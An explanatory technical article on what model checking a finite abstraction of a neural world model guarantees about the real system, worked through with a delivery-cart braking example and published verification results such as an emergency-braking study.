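# What a model-checked abstraction of a neural world model guarantees about the real environment

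## The environment, the network and the abstraction

A neural world model is a network trained to predict how an environment responds to actions. Given a robot's current situation and a motor command, for example, it predicts the situation a moment later. Engineers use such networks for planning, for training controllers in simulation and, more recently, for checking whether a controller is safe. Safety is hard to verify on the network directly because its inputs are continuous and can't all be tested. Researchers therefore extract a smaller model from the network, usually one with finitely many states, and use a program called a model checker to examine every behaviour of that model. The resulting proof is about the smaller model, but people near the robot need to know whether the robot itself is safe.

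Take a delivery cart that drives down a ten-metre corridor towards a wall and has to stop before it gets there.

### One policy in three settings

The *environment* is the real system: cart, brakes, floor and wall. Its *state* is whatever determines what can happen next, and a *transition* is the change from one state to the next after an action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the transition as a probability distribution over next states, given the current state and the action. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state. What happens next to the cart depends mostly on its speed and distance to the wall, but also on tyre grip and load, which it has no sensors for. Nobody has the environment's transition rule written down, and engineers know it only through measurements.

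The *world model*, or simply the network, stands in for that unknown rule. Zhu notes that people use the term loosely, for anything from learned simulators to video generators. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the standard narrow sense, which is a model that predicts what comes next from the current state or observation and an action. The cart's network takes the distance, speed and braking command and predicts the distance and speed a tenth of a second later, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread to allow for variation in grip and load.

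In some verification work, the learned part is smaller. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a trained network generates the camera image for a given state, and equations give the vehicle's motion. Together, the image network and the equations serve the same purpose as the cart's network.

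The *abstraction* is the small model. For the cart, it divides distance into steps of 10 cm and speed into steps of 0.1 m/s, up to 2 m/s. That makes two thousand cells, plus one for contact with the wall. A *state mapping* assigns each state to its cell. A cart at 3.27 m moving at 1.14 m/s belongs to the cell that covers 3.2 to 3.3 m and 1.1 to 1.2 m/s. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must gather momentum between two hills to climb out. Its cells are 0.05 wide in position and 0.005 wide in velocity.

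A cell does not specify the cart's exact position and speed, so two carts in the same cell can move to different cells. For example, a cart at 3.20 m with speed 1.19 m/s and another at 3.29 m with speed 1.10 m/s are both in the cell just described. If neither brakes, a tenth of a second later they are at about 3.08 m and 3.18 m, in different cells. The abstraction has to represent the different possible moves. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, give each possible move between cells a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

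The *policy* is the rule that chooses actions, and the world model predicts their consequences. The same policy runs in all three settings, but it receives sensor readings in the corridor, predicted states in the network, and only a cell in the abstraction. If the policy would brake at one corner of a cell and coast at another, a cautious abstraction must include both actions.

Every guarantee applies to a given policy or set of policies. Delgrange (2026) shows why this matters in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, using the example of a warehouse delivery agent trained on the main corridor. The agent identifies a rarely visited shortcut as high-reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the training data drive through it.

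### Properties, and what a checker computes

The usual form for an abstraction is a *Markov decision process*. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it by:

- a finite set of states, one of them initial;
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give for each state and available action a distribution over next states;
- a labelling, which attaches to each state the basic facts that hold there.

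"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the cart's abstraction, the states are the cells and the actions are braking commands. The wall cell has the label "collision", and the cells with speed below 0.1 m/s in the last metre before the wall have the label "parked". A fixed policy leaves no choice of action. If each transition also has a single probability, the process becomes a *Markov chain*, in which every finite path (sequence of states) has a definite probability.

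A *property* is a precise statement about paths. Temporal logic, the usual language for such statements, writes G for "always" and F for "eventually", with a step limit as a superscript where there is one. Three properties cover most of what people ask about the cart:

1. It never collides within T steps: G^≤T ¬collision.
2. It collides within T steps with probability at most p: P≤p [F^≤T collision].
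3. It eventually reaches its goal: F parked.

One recorded crash within T steps refutes the first of these, but no single run can refute the second. No finite run can refute the third, since the cart might still park later. A cart that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the first two and fails the third. Strictly speaking, the first is also false for any network whose predictions have a Gaussian spread, because a Gaussian gives some tiny probability to distances beyond the wall. Adams and colleagues work with probabilities because their models have such noise. Akinwande and colleagues confine the variation in their images to a bounded box of physical conditions such as lighting, so they can prove outright that no collision occurs in their model.

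For the second property the checker's computation is short enough to write down. Let p_k(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps from cell s. With k = 0, it is 1 in the collision cell and 0 everywhere else. Each further round keeps the collision cell at 1 and computes, for every other cell,

p_{k+1}(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p_k(s′),

where the sum runs over all cells s′ and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. After 100 rounds the program reads off the value at the starting cell. Where the abstraction leaves something open, such as a choice of action or a range of probabilities, the program takes the worst case in each cell at each round. It does not sample runs, so it cannot miss a rare one. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than ten billion states,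 so two thousand cells are no trouble.

Suppose the checker returns 0.001 for the cart with T = 100 (ten seconds of driving). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define a process M as satisfying "the probability of ψ is at most p" exactly when that bound holds under every policy that M permits. Every term in that definition refers to M, so the result for the cart means only that, in a process with 2,001 states, the paths that start in the initial cell and enter the collision cell within 100 transitions have a total probability of 0.001, in the worst case over whatever the abstraction leaves open. This is a theorem about a table of numbers, so it would stay true even if the real corridor floor became more slippery.

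### The two steps to the real corridor

Two more arguments have to connect the table to the cart. In full, the chain runs:

1. **Verdict.** The abstraction, under the policy, reaches a collision within 100 steps with probability at most 0.001.
2. **First step.** The abstraction is faithful to the network. Hence the network, run in a loop with the same policy, reaches a collision within 100 steps with probability at most some second number.
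3. **Second step.** The network is faithful to the environment. Hence the real cart, under the same policy, hits the wall within 100 steps with probability at most some third number.

The second and third numbers need not be 0.001, and the property may change too. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a general way to establish a property of a concrete model by checking the abstraction for a version of the property adjusted for the distance between the two models. If the abstract cart always stops at least 30 cm short of the wall (the *margin*), and matching positions in the abstraction and the network never differ by more than 20 cm, then the cart in the network stops short too. The kind of match determines which properties carry over and in which direction. The theory of simulation and bisimulation in computer science covers such matches.

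Model checking was developed on systems that looked easy to model accurately. A communication protocol, for example, is a set of written rules, and a model can copy them. Biological systems were harder to model because, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, scientists often understand biological mechanisms poorly. A model of such a mechanism is therefore a hypothesis, and in one study of a cell-signalling pathway, researchers later compared the model checker's outputs with laboratory experiments. A neural world model is much more like a biological model than a model of a protocol.

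Training gives limited support for the second step, because safety verification needs a bound on how far the system can deviate from the model. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that models fitted to minimise average prediction error describe a system well on average but provide no such bound.

A successful policy also does not show that the network underneath it is accurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated machines with known dynamics. They compared the internal state each model predicted with the one it inferred from what actually happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were poor after only a few steps. Models trained on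 images had particular trouble with speed, because a single image does not show it. In a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities raised its ten-step consistency score from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent but hardly changed the reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples and do not claim that every world model fails in this way. The trouble with speed is a concern for braking problems, because stopping distance depends on speed.

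### Three grades of faithfulness

"Faithful" can mean a proof, a statistical bound or a good test result.

A model is a *sound* abstraction of its target if someone has proved that it includes every behaviour of the target on a stated domain, such as all distances up to ten metres and all speeds up to 2 m/s. Adams and colleagues prove this for the first step without using test data. They compute linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above on each cell, then use these to bound the transition probabilities at every point of the cell. The resulting probability ranges may be much wider than the true ones, and wider ranges give the checker a larger worst case.

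A sound abstraction can also support conclusions about probabilities. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, extract a Markov chain from a network that writes manufacturing plans one symbol at a time. The chain drops unlikely continuations and collects their probability in separate end states. If such a chain reached some outcome with probability 0.001 and held a further 0.02 in those end states, the network's probability of that outcome would be certain to lie between 0.001 and 0.021. For a bad outcome, a report should quote the upper bound.

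A *probabilistically faithful* abstraction comes with a theorem that bounds its disagreement with the target, at a stated confidence and under a stated sampling distribution. Peper and colleagues build theirs directly from recorded runs of a system, without a world model, and their guarantee nests one probability inside another. With the cart's numbers, the guarantee would be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the cart collides in at most one run in a thousand. The one in a thousand is the *probability of failure* in future runs, while the 95 per cent is the *confidence*, which concerns the draw of the data. In the other 5 per cent of draws, the sample is misleading and the theorem puts no limit on how often the cart crashes. It is easy to make the mistake of multiplying or averaging the two figures as if they measured the same thing. The guarantee covers only the environment that supplied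 the data, and Peper and colleagues add a separate validation procedure for a new one.

An *empirically faithful* abstraction has matched its target in the cases tested, but no theorem guarantees that it matches in any others. The same three grades apply to the second step, where the network is the model and the environment is the target.

The emergency-braking study by Akinwande and colleagues is the published work most similar to the cart example, and it mixes two of the grades. The state is distance to an obstacle and speed, and a 100 by 100 grid divides the starting states. For each cell, the verifier bounds everything the model can do from there, then proves the cell safe, finds a failing run or leaves the cell undecided. It does not compute a collision probability. With a world model that renders colour images, it proved 4,677 cells safe, found a failing run in 3,498 and left 1,825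 undecided after 550 hours of GPU time. This first step, verifying the model, is sound. For the second step, checking the model against the environment, they compared rendered frames with held-out frames from a driving simulator and got a structural similarity of 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. This improved on the 0.489 of an earlier image generator, but they state that no formal guarantee links the rendered images to the camera.

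The second step is the hardest to make sound. Lützow and Althoff (2024) explain in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that one can check that a model covers a finite set of measurements, but cannot prove from them that it covers everything the system might do. Soundness about the environment therefore has to rest partly on an assumption, such as a limit on how slippery the floor can get.

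Each step can have any of the three grades, which makes nine combinations. A claim about the environment needs both steps, so it can be no firmer than the weaker one. Delgrange proposes that a verifier should always certify both whether the model satisfies the specification and how good the abstraction is. The cart's operator has only the first, a collision probability of 0.001 within 100 steps. The checker would print the same figure under any of the nine combinations, so the figure alone doesn't establish what is guaranteed about the real cart.

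## Which properties carry over from one model to another

The simplest way to compare two models is to ignore probabilities and compare only which moves are possible in each. The definitions below apply to both steps. The *target* is the network in the first step and the environment in the second.

### Simulation and bisimulation

An abstraction *simulates* its target if it can match every move that the target makes. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, defines this as a relation between states. For the cart, where a mapping h sends each state to its cell, the definition comes down to three conditions:

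1. If the target can start in state s, the abstraction can start in cell h(s).
2. If the target can move from s to s′, the abstraction can move from h(s) to h(s′).
3. The state s and the cell h(s) have the same labels.

The abstraction is an *over-approximation* because it may have moves that match nothing in the target. A *bisimulation* also requires the target to match every move of the abstraction, so whenever one cell can move to another, every state in the first can move to some state in the second.

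Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, build over-approximations in which one cell can move to another whenever at least one state in the first can move to at least one state in the second. No over-approximation with the same mapping has fewer moves. Conditions 1 to 3 still hold if more moves are added, which helps because the exact set often takes too much computation to find. Clarke, Grumberg and Long used such abstractions to verify a processor's arithmetic unit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

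Bisimulations are much harder to get. The two carts from earlier, at 3.20 m and 3.29 m, share a cell but move to different ones, so neither can make every move the abstraction allows from that cell. An exact match is sometimes possible for arithmetic on whole numbers. Adding one to any even number gives an odd number, so an abstraction that records only "even" or "odd" matches a counter exactly. But even for digital programs, Clarke and colleagues found that requiring an exact match generally allowed very little simplification.

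### Why safety carries over

To prove that safety carries over, let s₀, s₁, …, s_k be any run of the target. The abstraction can start in h(s₀) by condition 1, and applying condition 2 k times shows that h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(s_k) is a run of the abstraction. Suppose the model checker has shown that no run of the abstraction reaches a cell with the label "collision". Then h(s_k) does not have that label, and by condition 3 neither does s_k. Since the run was arbitrary, the target never collides.

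The proof does not depend on k, so it covers safety both within T steps and without a time limit. Clarke and colleagues prove the general theorem for any property built only from claims about all runs.

Simulation is also transitive. If the network simulates the environment and the abstraction simulates the network, then the abstraction simulates the environment, so a proof that the abstraction is safe covers the other two as well. The first condition is the hard one to meet. A network that predicts a single next position cannot simulate a floor on which the cart might end up in any of several positions. In practice, the network also matches the environment only approximately, and the error can grow at every step.

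### What the extra moves spoil

"The cart eventually parks" is also a claim about all runs, so a proof of it on an over-approximation carries over to the target, provided that every run of the target goes on forever. If a run can stop, the claim may not hold for the target. For example, a simulation might halt when the predicted distance leaves the range of the training data. The cart never parks in the halted run, although it parks in every run of the abstraction. Clarke and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a loop to each program's final state, so that a finished program stays in that state forever.

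More often, though, the abstraction loses the property, so there is nothing to carry over. For example, a policy might hold the cart at a steady 0.15 m/s until the last metre and then brake to a halt. The cart covers 1.5 cm in each step of a tenth of a second. A step from 3.29 m takes it to 3.275 m, which is in the same 10 cm cell, so the abstraction needs a move from that cell to itself. The cart leaves the cell within seven steps, but the abstraction doesn't record where in the cell the cart is, so it can repeat the move forever. As a result, "eventually parks" is false of the abstraction even though it is true of the network.

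An engineer could instruct the checker to ignore runs that stay in one cell forever, but this assumes that the target has no such runs, which someone has to prove. Here the seven-step limit proves it. On a thick carpet where the cart can get stuck, the same instruction would lead the checker to prove something false.

Claims that some good run *exists* fail in the opposite direction. Suppose that full braking takes 2 m/s off the cart's speed every second, so that stopping from speed v takes v²/4 metres. Consider the cell that covers 0.2 to 0.3 m from the wall and 1.0 to 1.1 m/s, with two carts in it:

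- Cart A is at 0.29 m with speed 1.00 m/s. It needs 0.25 m and stops in time.
- Cart B is at 0.21 m with speed 1.09 m/s. It needs about 0.30 m and hits the wall.

The abstraction includes A's braking, so "from this cell, some run avoids the wall" is true of it. But if the corridor and the policy always bring the cart into this cell in B's condition, no such run exists. The run in the abstraction combines B's arrival with A's braking, and no cart can do both.

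### Looking for a policy

The cart's policy is given, but engineers also use abstractions to search for one. A cautious search lets the policy choose the action at each step and an imaginary opponent choose which cell the cart lands in. In the example, the opponent would pick B's outcome, so braking from that cell would not count as a safe plan.

The target must also be able to carry out a plan made on the abstraction. If the abstraction's actions include reversing, for example, its plan may be useless to a cart without a reverse gear. *Alternating simulation* rules this out. As Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) state in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, it requires that for every action available in the abstraction, the target has some action whose every possible outcome matches a state the abstraction could have reached with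 its own action. Every controller that works on the abstraction then has a counterpart that works on the target.

However, the counterpart might depend on the cart's exact position, not just its cell. *Feedback refinement* is a stricter relation that removes this dependence by requiring that the target can use the *same* action as the abstraction. The controller can then look up the cell and send the command listed there. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) introduced the relation with examples in which alternating simulation holds but a controller that sees only cells can't perform the task.

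The drawback is that the abstraction must use a single command for everything in a cell. If nearby runs drift apart, that command can send the cart to so many different cells that the abstraction has no safe plan, even though the target has one. A finding that no plan exists therefore does not carry over to the target. In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan point out that conventional conservative abstractions can prove winning strategies for only one of the two players. Their abstraction adds a third truth value, "unknown", and can both prove and disprove that a strategy exists.

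### Safe is final, unsafe is provisional

If the given policy always brings the cart to the troublesome cell in A's condition, every real run stops in time. The abstraction still includes B's crash, so the checker reports "unsafe" and prints a run that ends at the wall. A run like this, which exists in the abstraction but not in the target, is called a *spurious counterexample*. A "safe" result from an over-approximation therefore holds for the target, but an "unsafe" result needs further investigation.

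The investigation begins by replaying the reported run in the network. Grumberg gives the algorithm for finite programs. It starts with all the target's initial states in the first cell of the run, computes every state they can move to, keeps only those in the second cell, and continues along the run. If the set ever becomes empty, no run of the target follows the reported path. The last cell before that point mixes states that the target reaches but cannot continue from (A, in the example) with states that could continue but that it never reaches (B). Splitting the cell to separate the two removes the false alarm, and the checker can run again. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, the original paper on the method, includes a test on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches.

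A cell of a neural network's state space contains infinitely many states, so the replay needs adjusting. One can enclose the set of next states in a slightly larger set. If the larger set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious. One can also run the network from individual starting points. If one of them reaches the wall, the crash is real in the network. If neither happens, the replay doesn't settle whether the counterexample is real. Grumberg's test for reported loops, such as the crawling cart's, repeats the loop a number of times that depends on how many concrete states its cells contain, so it can't be used when they contain infinitely many.

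A crash that occurs in the network may not occur in the real environment, because the network may model the brakes incorrectly. The next replay therefore uses the real cart, with a foam block in place of the wall and the starting distance and speed taken from the network's run. A collision with the foam confirms the danger. If the cart stops in time, the network was probably wrong about that case, although the cart could still slide into the foam on a freshly polished floor.

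Replays are harder when the property is a limit on probability. Showing that the collision probability exceeds 0.001 requires a set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than 0.001, and reproducing that set in the corridor would take thousands of drives.

### Under-approximation

An *under-approximation* leaves moves out instead of adding them. Grumberg's version allows a move from one cell to another only if *every* state in the first can move to some state in the second. A and B start in the same cell but are in different cells after a tenth of a second of full braking, so the under-approximation has no move from their starting cell.

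An under-approximation reverses the asymmetry because every run it keeps has a counterpart in the target. Any crash it contains is a real crash of the target and needs no replay. Finding no crashes means little, since the dangerous run may be among those left out. Claims that some safe run exists therefore carry over, but claims that all runs are safe do not.

Grumberg also combines the two in one model, with one set of moves for claims about all runs and another for claims about some run. This allows proofs of mixed properties, for example that wherever the cart goes, it has some way back to its dock.

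### Ranges of probability

Simulation records only which moves are possible, so it cannot preserve the probability of a collision. The exact relation for probabilities is probabilistic bisimulation, which goes back to Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, define it for decision processes. When the relation takes account of labels, two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and, for each action, the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. Any given property in the usual logics then has the same probability from either state. The probabilities must match exactly, so two positions of the cart whose collision probabilities differ in the sixth decimal place are not equivalent, and a grid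 over a trained network will almost never satisfy the condition.

A model with ranges of probability, like the one that Adams and colleagues build, is more practical. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, define such a model, now commonly called an *interval Markov decision process*, as the set of all ordinary decision processes whose transition probabilities lie within given limits. They intended it partly to represent states that differ in their probabilities but share an aggregate state. For a given policy, their algorithm computes the tightest range of expected reward that holds for every process in the set. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the method to the probability of reaching a set of states.

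A version of the cart with three states, "driving", "parked" and "collision", is small enough to work through by hand. Parked carts stay parked, and a collision ends the run. From "driving", the probabilities for one step lie in these ranges:

| Next state | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| driving | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| parked | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| collision | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The three probabilities must add up to 1 at every step. The worst allowed choice is 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. Under it, the probability of a collision within one step is 0.03, and within two steps it is

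0.03 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.054.

The best allowed choice is 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, which gives 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.017. Every process in the set therefore has a two-step collision probability between 0.017 and 0.054. With no limit on the number of steps, the worst-case collision probability b satisfies b = 0.03 + 0.80b, so b = 0.15, and the best case is 0.01/0.30, or about 0.033.

In this example the worst choice is the same at every step, but in general it can vary. Adams and colleagues allow for this with an *adversary*, a rule that selects the probabilities anew at each step and can depend on the whole history. This freedom is necessary because the cart passes through different points of a cell at different times, and each point has its own probabilities.

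Replacing each range with a single number is simpler but can give a false guarantee about the network. The midpoints of the ranges, 0.75, 0.23 and 0.02, define a valid Markov chain with a two-step collision probability of 0.035, so a checker would confirm that the probability is at most 0.04. If the network's true probabilities are the worst ones in the table, its two-step collision probability is 0.054, which exceeds that bound.

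With ranges, a claim about a threshold has three possible outcomes. "At most 0.06 within two steps" is true of every process in the set, "at most 0.01" is false of every one, and "at most 0.03" is true of only some, so the abstraction is too coarse to decide that last claim. Adams and colleagues prove that the network's own probability lies between the two bounds. They sort starting cells into those where the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95, those where it does not, and those where the bounds leave this undecided. They then split the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. For a car overtaking an obstacle, this took about 36 minutes and produced roughly 10,000 states, a fifth of what a uniformly fine grid would have needed.

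The crawling cart shows that a probability range can be as wide as 0 to 1. At a steady 0.15 m/s, a cart at the far end of its cell is certain to stay for another step, and one at the near end is certain to leave. The adversary can set the probability of staying to 1 every time, so the lower bound on the probability of ever parking falls to 0.

### Why the labels have to match

Without condition 3, the label condition, no verdict would carry over. An abstraction with a single cell, a single move from that cell to itself, and no "collision" label can match every move of any system. A checker would verify that this abstraction is safe, and only the label condition prevents it from counting as an abstraction of a system that can collide.

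In practice, labelling errors occur at the boundaries of regions. Suppose the cart must stay at least 25 cm from the wall. The cell from 20 to 30 cm then contains both permitted and forbidden positions. If the engineer doesn't label it "forbidden", the checker can approve a policy that takes the cart to 22 cm. Adams and colleagues avoid this by requiring a grid in which every labelled region consists of whole cells. Delgrange and colleagues, whose state mapping is itself a trained network, explicitly assume that a state and its abstract counterpart always have the same labels.

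When grid cells cross the boundary, cautious labelling also works for claims about all runs. A cell is labelled "forbidden" if any state in it is forbidden, and "parked" only if all its states are parked. Either way, the condition only compares the labels of two models, so it doesn't establish that a cart the network classifies as parked has actually stopped.

### Properties and relations compared

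The slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) sort properties by whether they concern all runs or some run, and by whether they require something to hold always or eventually. The first distinction matters most for transfer. In the table below, "true" means that a "true" verdict on the abstraction also holds for the target, and "false" means that a "false" verdict does. All rows except the last assume a fixed policy, and every entry assumes matching labels.

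| Property | Over-approximation | Under-approximation | Bisimulation | Interval Markov decision process | Feedback refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision within T steps | true | false | both | bounds on its probability | true |
| No collision ever | true | false | both | bounds on its probability | true |
| Eventually parks | true, if no run of the target stops early | false | both | bounds on its probability | true |
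| Collision probability at most p | neither | neither | both, if the bisimulation is probabilistic | both, unless p lies between the bounds | neither |
| Some safe run exists | false | true | both | true, if the lower bound on safety is above 0 | false |
| Some policy guarantees safety | neither | neither | both, if actions match too | true, for safety with at least a stated probability | true |

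## Extraction with proof: the abstraction covers everything the network can do

Over-approximation is easy to define but harder to establish for a neural network, because the definition covers infinitely many states. Fix a policy and a domain D of network states. Let N(s) be the set of states that the network can predict as the next state after s when the policy chooses the action, and let h be the state mapping. The abstraction is *sound on D* if

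for every s in D and every s′ in N(s), the abstraction allows a move from h(s) to h(s′).

If the labels also match, a "no collision" verdict carries over to the network, as explained earlier. The condition doesn't involve the environment, so even a network that wrongly predicts good braking on ice can have a sound abstraction.

### From one cell to a table of moves

Take the cart's cell from 3.2 to 3.3 m and 1.1 to 1.2 m/s, and suppose the policy coasts everywhere in it. Leaving the Gaussian spread aside for now, the construction goes as follows:

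1. Bound the network's output over the whole cell. A program passes the rectangle of inputs through the network layer by layer and replaces each nonlinear operation with simpler functions that lie above and below it. Suppose it finds that every predicted distance is between 3.06 and 3.22 m and every predicted speed between 1.08 and 1.21 m/s.
2. List the cells that this output rectangle touches. It touches three distance bands and three speed bands, which makes nine cells.
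3. Add a move from the starting cell to each of the nine.

If the network has learned coasting perfectly, its actual predictions run from 3.08 to 3.19 m with no change of speed, so they fall in only two of the nine cells. The other seven moves appear because the bound is loose. They don't affect soundness, but any of them may lead to a spurious crash.

When the network predicts a Gaussian distribution, each move needs a range of probabilities. Suppose the predicted distance has a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability of landing between 3.1 and 3.2 m is highest when the mean is at the middle of that band, 3.15 m, and lowest when the mean is as far from the middle as the bound allows, at 3.06 m. The move to that band therefore gets the range 0.21 to 0.68. The exact range of means would give 0.34 to 0.68.

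Adams and colleagues prove that this rule is correct in any number of dimensions, after a change of coordinates that makes the noise independent in each. Their main theorem, which puts the probability of satisfying a property between the two bounds computed on the abstraction, applies to every starting state in the domain of the process

x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + v_k,

where f is a trained network, one for each available action, and v_k is Gaussian noise with a fixed spread.

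The networks in this 2022 work were small. For a system with two state variables, a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons produced an abstraction with 1,500 states in about 65 seconds. The largest case, with five variables and five layers of 100 neurons, took about two hours and produced roughly 15,000 states.

The theorem applies to the network plus Gaussian noise, and it takes that noise as given. Adams and colleagues trained their networks on data from nonlinear systems in the literature, but the theorem has no term for the difference between the network f and the system that produced the data.

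### Emergency braking through a generated camera

A grid is feasible over five variables but not over camera images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained a network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, then joined it to the controller. The combined network takes that state and two *latent variables*, which represent the differences between images taken in the same state, so the grid only has to cover the state. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce.

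Akinwande and colleagues apply the same idea in the emergency-braking study described earlier, where the state is the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second. Twenty times a second, a perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A controller trained by reinforcement learning converts this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. The state then changes by

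d′ = d − 0.05 v,  v′ = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u).

The starting states cover distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, so each of the 10,000 cells is 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A cell counts as verified if the car stops within 238 steps (11.9 seconds) without reaching the obstacle, from every state in the cell and for every image the surrogate camera can produce. The verifier tracks a set of states from each starting cell, rather than building a table of moves between cells. Soundness means that the set at each step contains every state the modelled car could be in. For some cells, the verifier also works backwards from the obstacle, computing a set that includes every state from which a collision is possible.

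Akinwande and colleagues used two surrogate cameras. The grayscale one comes from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), which introduced this benchmark. It has four latent variables with no physical meaning. The colour one is a new world model whose single latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof allows the sun to jump to a new altitude every twentieth of a second. These jumps only add to the behaviours the proof covers, so a verified cell is also safe under a steady sun.

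| Surrogate camera | Verifier | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first two rows concern the same surrogate and controller. The new method verified all but one of the 3,868 cells that the earlier method left unresolved, so the earlier method had failed on those cells because its bounds were loose. On the colour model, the verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last fifth of the cells on the grayscale benchmark took 880 of the 1,043 hours.

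A cell is falsified if any run from it fails, so it may still contain safe states. Many falsified cells are also little evidence about the quality of the controller. At full braking the modelled car slows by 7.93 m/s every second, so from speed v it needs about v²/15.9 metres to stop. By this calculation, no controller could stop the car in time from roughly 32 per cent of the starting region, and the falsified cells make up about 35 per cent of that region.

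The guarantees for the verified cells hold only for the surrogate system because, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The equations of motion are also a model, and they contain no disturbance term, so a given command always produces the same deceleration, whether the road is wet or dry.

The policy in the colour experiment also differs from the one released with the benchmark. The released perception network uses attention, which current verifiers bound poorly, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours per network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. The attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for the convolutional network.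 Each guarantee applies only to the policy that was verified, so the guarantees for the 4,677 verified cells don't apply to a car that uses the released network.

### Removing the variation

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, take the opposite approach to image variation. Their world model has no latent variables and generates one image for each state. They argue that latent variables without physical meaning have no natural limits, and that giving them a generous range makes the computed sets grow very large. In their mountain car test, the sets from a surrogate with latent variables grew to cover the whole state space, and the verifier could not certify any starting cell. With the deterministic model, it certified about 96 per cent of the cells from which all sampled runs with the true images reached the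 goal.

Both proofs can be sound, but they cover different sets of images. A deterministic model doesn't vary the lighting, so a proof about it covers one image per state. That is enough for the three benchmarks that Geng and colleagues use, where the camera image depends only on the state. On a road, the same position produces different images at noon and at dusk, and a proof about one doesn't cover the other. Akinwande and colleagues use more computation to cover a stated range of sun altitudes.

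Geng and colleagues also measure how far runs with the world model drift from runs with the true images, derive a statistical bound on the drift and widen the final computed sets by that bound. This gives a probabilistic guarantee about the system the surrogate imitates, rather than a proof about the surrogate alone. In their tests, that system was itself a simulation. The widening has little effect on the mountain car, where 94 per cent of the successful cells are still certified. For the cart-pole, where small errors grow quickly, the share falls from 85 to 13 per cent.

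### Where the domain ends

Soundness on a domain doesn't settle what happens when the network predicts a state outside it. The delivery cart's grid stops at 2 m/s, but on a slight slope the network might predict 2.05 m/s, which has no cell. If the program dropped that move, the abstraction would omit the rest of the run, including any crash it ends in, and a "safe" verdict could be false.

Adams and colleagues collect everything outside the domain into one extra state that no run can leave, and they count a run as successful only if it stays inside the domain. The lower bound on success is therefore valid without any analysis of the network outside the domain. But a cart that briefly leaves the domain by reaching 2.05 m/s and then brakes safely counts as a failure. The theorem does not cover carts that start outside the domain.

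A proof also covers only a limited range of environmental conditions. For example, a proof for sun altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees does not cover driving at night. Katz and colleagues' proof covers only images that their generator can produce, so they measured how far each training image was from the nearest such image. These distances are useful evidence about coverage, but only for the images they had collected.

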